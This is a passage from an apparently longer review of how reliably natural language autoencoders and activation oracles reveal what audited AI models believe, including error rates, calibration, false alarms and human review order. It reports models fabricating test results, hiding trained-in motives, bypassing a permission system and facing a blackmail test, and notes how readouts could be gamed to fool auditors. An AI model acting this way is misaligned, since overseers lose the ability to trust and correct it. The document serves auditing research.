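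A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto trained small models on invented stories in which every fact was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The readout placed her at a market with a mirror and scored 0.94, and the reconstruction depended on both false claims. Training had produced a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor, in which "market" helped to identify an activation from a story about a forest. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor instead, the reconstruction lost most of its dependence on the coded words but still depended on true claims.

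Full-sized NLAs have so far shown little sign of using their words as a code, which rewording should break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased readouts, reordered them and translated them into French, and reconstruction fell only slightly. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model reword readouts from one released NLA, and the resulting loss was 2.1% of the gap between the original readout and another activation's description. The released NLAs seem to score well because they capture the gist. In Dingeto's tests, paraphrased readouts kept 89% of the score, while readouts with their content words masked kept 4%.

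The score can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A readout that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the best single guess depends on the average of the remaining activations, and left and right average to zero. With activations of length 1 and average *μ*(*z*) given the readout, the lowest achievable loss is

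$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

which is 2 both with and without the word "horizontal". Flow-NLA avoids this particular blind spot, although its reward still has no term for truth.

Generating several readouts and keeping the best one also helps little. Dingeto sampled five per activation and used a separate judge of truth, rather than the reconstruction score, to choose among them. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because there were few accurate readouts to choose from. Someone trying to deceive an auditor could also exploit the reconstruction score. On another small model, Dingeto replaced a true word in a readout with a false one. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173 points, but one chosen to keep the score high lowered it by 0.022.

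A high score shows that the readout as a whole contains enough information to tell its activation apart from unrelated ones, as in Denamganaï's comparisons. A low score suggests that the readout left a lot out. Neither score shows that a particular claim is true, that one tool confabulates less than another, or that a tool confabulates less after more training. An audit report that gives the fraction of variance explained as a measure of reliability has not given an error rate.

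### Confidence scores for activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question, so its error rate depends on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about 10%. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave several verbalizers the activation from the last token of each of 1,560 short texts and scored the answers from 0 to 1. An oracle reading Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.38 on questions about gist and 0.47 on details. For the larger Mistral-Small-24B, the scores were 0.45 and 0.54. Both oracles did better on details, unlike the Opus 4.6 NLA, perhaps because a question about a detail already indicates what sort of answer to give. Zhao and colleagues point out that a wrong answer doesn't show whether the oracle failed to read the information or lost it while composing the answer.

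With error rates this high, it would help to know which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways of attaching a confidence to each answer. Each target model had learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without writing it. Four oracles tried to name the word from the target model's activations alone, 6,000 times for each method.

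A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap in each bin between accuracy and stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

*n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and ECE is the expected calibration error. An oracle that always reported its average accuracy as its confidence would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for choosing between answers. The researchers also measured separation, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A separation of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the range across the four oracles.

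| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice from the 20 possible words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were right. One oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time but was right 22% of the time, a calibration error of 0.78. Another gave higher confidence, on average, to its wrong answers. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement across the repeated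 answers was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

Making the oracle choose from the list of 20 words worked best and also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. When oracles answered freely, they often gave a generic word such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these failures, the same oracle picked the right word from the list, so it had extracted more information from the activation than its free answer showed.

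An auditor looking for an unknown hidden motive has no such list, as Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, agreement among samples is the safest choice, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune it. But every target model in this study had a secret, so the study measured only whether oracles name the right one. An auditor also needs to know how often oracles report a secret when the model has none. A forced choice would always do so, because it always returns one of the candidates.

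### False alarms over many tokens

Auditors seldom rely on one readout. To measure whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readouts at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. A rule like this gives a rare error many chances to occur. If an innocent token produces a false flag with probability *q*, and the *n* tokens are independent, the chance of flagging an innocent transcript is

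$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a tool falsely flags one token in 100 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 tokens is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39.5%. At one token in 1,000, the chance is 4.9%. Reading more tokens can cancel the benefit of a better tool, since at one in 1,000 the chance over 500 tokens is 39.4%.

*q* can realistically be well above 1%. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 4.7 million readouts, one for every token of its transcripts. Some came from models that concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". On identical prompts that contained none of these words, readouts contained the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another model's secret word at up to 2.8%. This difference is good evidence that the readouts carried real information,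 but at a rate of 2.8%, an auditor who searched 50 independent tokens for the wrong word would still find it at least once in 76% of transcripts.

A badly chosen question can mislead auditors more than a bad tool can. In one of the collections, the prompt told the model to protect an access code and users tried to extract it. The judge classified 68% to 86% of readouts as being about the threat, but the rate was no higher during attacks than outside them, because a model that was only following its instructions also met the question's criterion. Any rule based on that question would flag every transcript. Testing the question on a few innocent transcripts first would expose the problem.

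Requiring more than one flag reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. The table assumes that each transcript has 50 independent tokens, and that each token has a 1% chance of being flagged in transcripts without the problem and a 5% chance in transcripts with it.

| Flags required | Innocent transcripts flagged | Problem transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 72.1% |
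| 3 | 1.4% | 45.9% |

The right-hand column matters because real signals can be brief. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail someone, its readouts revealed awareness of the test less often than its own words did. The relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens mostly missed it. Even readouts from tokens next to the passage did not mention a test.

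Choosing tokens well may ease this trade-off. Torrielli, Barmina and their colleagues ranked tokens by their place in the chat, such as in a user's message or the model's reply. In three of their four collections, reading the top 5% of tokens found the threat nearly as often (95.8%) as reading them all. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false flag, reading 50 tokens of a 1,000-token transcript instead of all of them cuts the chance of at least one false flag from 63% to 4.9%. This assumes that the chosen tokens produce false flags at no higher a rate than the others, which the study did not test. A verbalizer could be most likely to falsely report threats in the same places where real ones usually appear.

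The weakest assumption in these calculations is that false flags on different tokens are independent. Neighbouring tokens give similar readouts, and an innocent conversation about hacking may set off many more false flags than one about cookery, so the false flags are concentrated in fewer transcripts. If all 50 tokens were always flagged together, a rate of 1% per token would produce false alarms in only 1% of transcripts instead of 39.5%. Requiring two or three flags would then achieve nothing, because every false alarm would have 50. It is better to run the complete rule on innocent transcripts and count how many it flags.

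### How large a sample an error rate needs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their rule to 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and it flagged two. They treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor and compared it with the rates on 16 tests, 10 of which exceeded 5%. But the 95% confidence interval for two in 50 runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. If these 50 transcripts are the only comparison, a test on which the rule flags 8% of transcripts may not differ from ordinary use.

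A perfect record can mislead even more. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 trials without an error, *p* is 4.9%, so a true error rate near 5% remains possible. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 takes 299 trials without an error, and below one in 1,000 takes 2,995.

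These bounds matter more when an auditor applies a rule that covers many tokens. Suppose an auditor checks 60 innocent tokens, finds no false flags, and decides to treat a transcript as suspicious if any of 50 tokens is flagged. The result is still consistent with a false-flag rate of 4.9% per token, and at that rate the rule would flag 92% of innocent transcripts.

Claims from one readout, and readouts from one transcript, tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. With *m* claims per readout and a correlation *ρ* between them, a common approximation is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. A thousand claims from 100 readouts, with a correlation of 0.2, provide about as much evidence as 357 independent ones. Both transcripts that the rule wrongly flagged in the coding sample were conversations about designing evaluations,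 so the false alarms depended on the subject of the conversation. An auditor who wants to know how the rule behaves should therefore count transcripts rather than tokens, and should include transcripts that shouldn't be flagged but cover the subjects most likely to trigger the rule.

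## Testing readouts about what a model believes

Auditors can compare readouts with the text to measure how often a tool gets names, events and themes wrong, but they can't measure this way how often it is wrong about what a model believed or intended. Those errors matter more to a release decision.

Suppose a model makes up test results in 100 conversations but knows it is doing so in only 50. One verbalizer writes "inventing a narrative" only in those 50. Another writes it in all 100, because it infers from the activations that no test took place and assumes the model knew. The second verbalizer is therefore wrong about the model's knowledge in half of the conversations. But if the two tools' readouts are otherwise alike, a judge who compares them with the transcripts will give both tools about the same error rate, because the results were made up in every conversation.

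Claims about cognition could be right more or less often than checkable claims. They tend to be broad, and broad claims about the text are more accurate than detailed ones. But verbalizers learned to write about thinking from another model's guesses, and their later training didn't correct those guesses. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about cognition. This is sensibly cautious, but the error rate for claims about cognition could be lower, and the rate for checkable claims varies widely with the type of claim.

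Claims about cognition also differ in what makes them true. Denamganaï separates truths that depend on an activation alone from truths about the whole computation, such as what the model plans. "The model represents this as a test" describes the content of a state. "The model refused because it suspected a test" explains the model's behaviour, and could be false even if the model did suspect a test.

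Researchers have tried three indirect tests of claims about what a model believes. They vary the conditions and see whether the readouts change as expected, plant a secret in a model and see whether a tool finds it, or check whether readouts help anyone predict what the model will do.

### Text inversion and vague answers

A tool can seem to read a model's thoughts when it is only paraphrasing nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. Much of an activation oracle's training consists of predicting words near an activation, so the oracle becomes good at recovering them. If a model has just written that a customer sounds angry, the oracle can recover those words and report that the model is worried about the customer's anger, which anyone could have guessed from the transcript.

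Activations contain enough of the input text for a readout to copy it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested how well a trained model could rebuild a passage from another model's activations. It used BLEU, which scores overlap with the original from 0 to 100. The score was above 95 with the activations of every token, but at best 13 with a single activation from Llama 3, although the rebuilt text often had a similar meaning. An oracle that receives the activations for a whole passage is therefore close to reading the transcript. An NLA reads one activation at a time and has less to copy, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its readouts still sometimes quote the text word for word.

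An oracle is itself a language model, so it can also answer from its own knowledge. When researchers asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, the answers mostly reflected what the oracles had learned in their own pretraining.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested oracles on three tasks where text inversion could not help: predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, telling whether a user's preference had swayed a chain of reasoning that never mentioned the user, and identifying what confused a model whose logic puzzle lacked a key fact. The oracles did no better than chance, or barely better, on all three. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues partly dispute this in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). On a similar task about swayed reasoning, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right half the time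 because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well (a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance). An auditor who read only the answers would have learned nothing, even though the oracle had some relevant information.

Vague answers are harder to deal with than wrong ones because no later finding can count against them. An oracle might answer, for example, that a model is "weighing its approach", which fits almost any activation. The oracles in these tests were often this vague, and gave confident false details when the researchers pressed them to be specific. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle to make more specific claims, hallucinations rose at first, which they attribute to specific claims being easier to prove wrong. An auditor should therefore decide what would count as a wrong answer before asking a question. The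 auditor should also put the same question to an oracle without the activations and to an ordinary model given the transcript.

Readouts sometimes pass a test that rules out both copying and prior knowledge. In the secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, the readouts contained different words for different models even though the prompts were identical, so the verbalizer could not have copied the words from the prompt. It had also been trained on the original model before anyone added the secrets, so it could not have learned them in advance, and the words must have come from the activations.

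### Changing the conditions

Researchers can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, but they can change things that should make the belief stronger or weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. Under their rule, the model counted as aware if any of the readouts from 50 random tokens mentioned a test. They separately recorded whether the model mentioned a test in writing.

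The readouts indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model's written output never mentioned a test. Written suspicion of a test appeared in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation. A second control used real conversations that had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, because these can look like safety tests. The rate was also low in these conversations, which is evidence against the idea that readouts mention a test whenever a conversation is about something sinister.

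Next, they steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activations as it runs. The vector was the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a similar prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the awareness measured from readouts, and subtracting it lowered that measure. They also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit. Six showed almost no awareness before steering. In the other three, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the measured awareness and the model's written suspicions.

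Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are good evidence that the readouts track something related to being tested. But Šekrst and Geld's doubt remains, because the readouts may be tracking the prompt's artificiality rather than a belief. For example, the grader counted the phrase "a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. GPQA is a well-known science benchmark, and a model can recognise its format without concluding that it is being tested. Rewriting the question as a chat message removes the format, so the readouts would change even if the tool were only describing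 the text.

Steering avoids that problem because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added the vector to the same activations that the verbalizer reads, so a rise in measured awareness may show only that the verbalizer detects the vector. The three evaluations in which the model's written suspicions fell along with the readouts are the most convincing evidence, because they link the readouts to the model's behaviour.

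Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure is relative and uncalibrated, so finding awareness in 20% of transcripts does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. Reading more tokens raises both the figure and the number of false alarms, even if the model's beliefs stay the same. Comparisons between evaluations can also mislead if one produces much longer responses, because a random sample then misses more of the relevant passages. It is safest to compare the same evaluation under two conditions.

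It would be simpler to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, but the question might prompt it to reach a conclusion it had not reached before, and the answer is only useful if the model is honest.

### Planting a secret

Planting a secret in a model gives testers a known answer to check readouts against, which they lack for evaluation awareness. The hidden-motive exercise, in which auditing agents with NLAs did better than those without, used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score another model's responses during training. One such bias was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

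To succeed, agents had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases, not just notice odd behaviour. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate where it didn't belong, and found readouts describing this as one of the "known reward model biases". Such readouts appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's turn, before it had written anything. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

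The result depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so the absence of something from the readouts is weak evidence that the model isn't hiding it.

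The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented paper, and it might have named the biases from memory. That would still be good evidence that the model knows about them, because a copy's memory is evidence about the original, but weaker evidence that the model was thinking of them when it added the chocolate.

A test on a single secret is a small sample. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The tools included activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, but not NLAs.

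With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools raised success to between 52% and 58% by using a second model to generate many varied prompts, without access to the target's internals. The five tools that read or altered activations had mixed results, depending on how the researchers had trained the target. The table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, when the agent had one of these tools in addition to chat.

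| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained on examples of not confessing | Also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations demonstrating it | about 0 | −3.8 |

Some large successes don't show up in the averages. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Two of the prompting tools reached 15 of 16. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find the behaviour towards Anthropic researchers.

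A tool can even distract an agent from evidence it would otherwise find. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. But AuditBench can't show how often a tool would lead to a false accusation, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Auditors also need to know this rate, and could measure it by adding models without a planted behaviour.

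### Predicting what the model would do

If a readout correctly explains why a model did something, it should help a reader predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates its causes by experiment.

CHIVE runs a model 30 times on a prompt and has Claude Opus 4.6 look for odd behaviour in the responses. Opus then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to see which edits change how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When Opus renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

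Each edit became a claim that changing the prompt in that way would substantially alter the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the behaviour's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. A predictor read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use an activation-reading tool up to five times. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score measures how well the probabilities separated true claims from false ones, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

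| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone, and the NLA made Gemini perform much worse. The tools also did not help on a second target, Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers allowed more tool calls. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

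The predictors did use the readouts, which sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text. Nothing in the readouts suggested that Gemma represented this limitation, so the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what chatbots do would not change the recommendation. Other readouts misled the predictor. When a user asked about the goals that video streamers set, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The readouts mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. The theme of those readouts was reasonable, since xqc is a famous streamer, but it did not show why Gemma had used the name.

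Readouts almost never state a cause. A judge checked the NLA readouts that the predictor had chosen for 479 true claims and found only three claims whose readouts explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The judge may have missed some, because the researchers hand-checked only the readouts it flagged. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood planted a telltale word in one group of readouts and found that a language-model judge overlooked it. Still, if clear causal statements had been common, the predictors should have benefited from them.

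The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. An auditor could make the same mistake by dropping a correct suspicion about a cause because the readouts don't mention it.

Two other studies found the same gap. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions, with a square marking the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a readout whether the square had influenced it. They checked the judge's decision by removing the square and asking Qwen again. The judge's performance improved early in NLA training but not afterwards, and none of their improvements to the NLA raised it.

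Sood put pressure on two models as they answered opinion questions, for example by stating what most people thought. Simple classifiers recovered the model's answer from the readouts almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with a score of at least 0.81 where there was enough data. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the pressure had changed the answer. This last score was much higher on another set of questions, but that set contained only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have relied on similar wording.

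Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. Sood's results suggest that the problem is the verbalizer instead, because linear probes on the same activations did better than the readouts. Adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one, so training does not reward the verbalizer for including the true one. If Sood is right, a different training objective could produce readouts that report causes.

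A tool that can't identify causes might still suggest explanations that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published as examples of what NLAs can reveal. Karvonen's team described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the readouts, and asked for possible causes. Both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The team knew the answers when writing the descriptions, which could have made guessing easier, but the result suggests that auditors should write down their own explanations before opening the readouts.

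### Why the results differ

A planted secret is easier to notice than an ordinary cause because it doesn't belong in the conversation. An auditor who sees reward-model bias in the readouts of a recipe can find it suspicious without a theory of how the model works. In CHIVE, the cause was usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and it appeared in the readouts along with everything else there. The successful audits therefore show that readouts can reveal content missing from the transcript, but CHIVE shows that they add little when the content is already visible and the question is whether it affected the model's behavior.

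The transcript was also more useful to the predictors in CHIVE than to the auditors of a model trained to conceal its motive. Opus 4.8 is far more capable than Gemma-3-27B and could often work out from the text why Gemma had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect when they asked models about the writers of essays, blogs and books. From the text alone, Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B, the model that readouts had helped. Readouts might add more when the auditor is no more capable than the audited model, as is likely with a new frontier model. Even then, they wouldn't help with causes they leave out.

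Each kind of evidence therefore supports a different kind of claim:

| Claim | Closest test | Support for readouts |
|---|---|---|
| The model has something in mind that its text never mentions | Planted secrets | Good when they mention it, weak when they don't |
| The model suspects a test more in one condition than in another | Evaluation-awareness manipulations | Good for the direction, with doubt about whether it is a belief |
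| The model suspected a test in this conversation | None with a known answer | Unmeasured |
| The model acted as it did because of a particular belief or cue | CHIVE and the influence tests | No better than the transcript so far |

Claims in safety reports often belong in more than one row. In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues cite a claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This describes a belief, but it is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was forbidden. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them experimentally. They also note that the behaviours in safety reports are more sophisticated than those in CHIVE, and may have clearer representations for a tool to find.

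These tests give little support to the Mythos 5.1 readout about "inventing a narrative." The transcript already showed that the test results were made up, so a readout that mentions fabrication is less surprising than one that reveals a planted secret. Anthropic's account describes no comparison with a version of the conversation in which the model had more or less reason to know that it hadn't run any tests. Even if the model did know, the readout can't show that this knowledge affected its decision to report the results.

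## Who should read the readouts, and when

Nobody has measured how often a verbalizer is wrong about what a model knows, so an audit's conclusion on that point depends heavily on the people who read the verbalizer's output. The human reviewers in the Mythos 5.1 assessment started from grouped findings, so they probably saw the tool's conclusion before forming their own. Developers can change that order, add readers, train them, hold them accountable, or test them with readouts from other transcripts.

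### Judging the transcript first

Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they know what the police expect them to find. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early demonstration in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias.

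Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners receive information. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document and forms an opinion of the letter shapes before seeing the suspect's handwriting. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its mistake after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

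*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. A transcript is more objective than a readout and less likely to suggest a conclusion, so it should come first, even though the readout may be more relevant to a claim about cognition.

An auditor following this procedure would read the transcript, estimate the probability that the model knew its test results were false, and copy out the passages the estimate is based on. Often the transcript won't settle the question, and the auditor would record that. A written record makes it harder to later credit the readout with discovering a fabrication that was already plain from the transcript.

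Studies of AI advice give this procedure only moderate support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, designs that push people to think when they make a decision. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. The forcing designs made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

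When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it in 64% of cases with ordinary explanations and 48% with forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with ordinary explanations and 27% with forcing, compared with 49% for people without AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit may come from any interruption rather than from deciding first. Across all questions, forcing did not significantly change accuracy. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so auditors may resist a procedure that works.

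Professionals who decide first can become too attached to their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight saw them only after recording provisional diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its predictions from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. On findings where experts usually agree, the group that decided first was slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

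The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the predictions, or 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI alone was more accurate than they were, so they probably should have changed more. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first took no extra time.

Whether this attachment helps depends on how often the advice is right. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted their own. When contradicted, they kept 84% of their correct answers and gave up 59% of their wrong ones. Participants were usually right, so wrong advice contradicted them much more often than right advice did. As a result, wrong advice lost about 12 correct answers per 100 cases, while right advice gained about six. Advice shown this way would have to be right roughly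 two-thirds of the time to improve accuracy.

An auditor's early estimate of what the model knew may be little better than a guess, and defending it would mean disregarding a correct readout. Auditors should therefore record a probability instead of a verdict, and write down a reason whether they change it or not. None of these studies tested that remedy.

In a stricter arrangement, the first reader never sees the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. Across more than 50,000 human choices, this method beat giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. Auditors may be close to that level when they judge claims about cognition. The method also needs an AI that answers the same question as the person, but a verbalizer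 produces phrases that someone still has to interpret.

The main drawback of judging the transcript first is the time it takes to read it properly. A short conversation takes little time, and the auditor should read it anyway, but a long coding session can take hours.

### When a second reader helps

The aviation experiments offer little support for adding a second person as a safeguard. Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flight tasks described earlier, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped to watch the gauges and map while also doing multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as students working alone. In a companion study, pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

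Skitka cites research showing that people make less effort when they share responsibility. The two students also saw the same aid on the same screen, so the same false instruction could mislead both. If each reader misses a problem with probability *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With *m* at 40%, two readers would both miss 16% of problems if their misses were independent, and 28% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second reader would catch no problems that the first missed.

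A second auditor should therefore work without seeing the first one's conclusion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives a further reason. When the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Similarly, an auditor who would question the phrase "inventing a narrative" in a raw readout may accept it in a colleague's notes.

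Having two people read every transcript would double the work. The MASAI mammography trial tested a rule that required fewer readings. Commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

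Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the trial's final results for nearly 106,000 women. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, those diagnosed after screening missed them, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but it did not establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

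These are strong results for assigning readers by risk, although the software also helped radiologists detect cancers, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Researchers had validated the risk score against confirmed cancers, but nobody has validated readouts as a measure of how likely a model is to be deceptive. If only suspicious readouts got a second reading, those where the verbalizer missed deception would never get one.

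Auditors could instead send a transcript to a second reader if the finding could change the release decision, or if the readout changed the first reader's estimate a lot. They could also send a few others, chosen at random, to see what single readers miss. Giving a quarter of transcripts a second reader would add about a quarter to the reading time.

### Training readers on the tool's failures

Telling people to check an aid does little to reduce their errors. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, errors did not fall significantly when students were told they must verify the aid's directions, or when the word "Verify" appeared beside each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 for students who had ordinary training.

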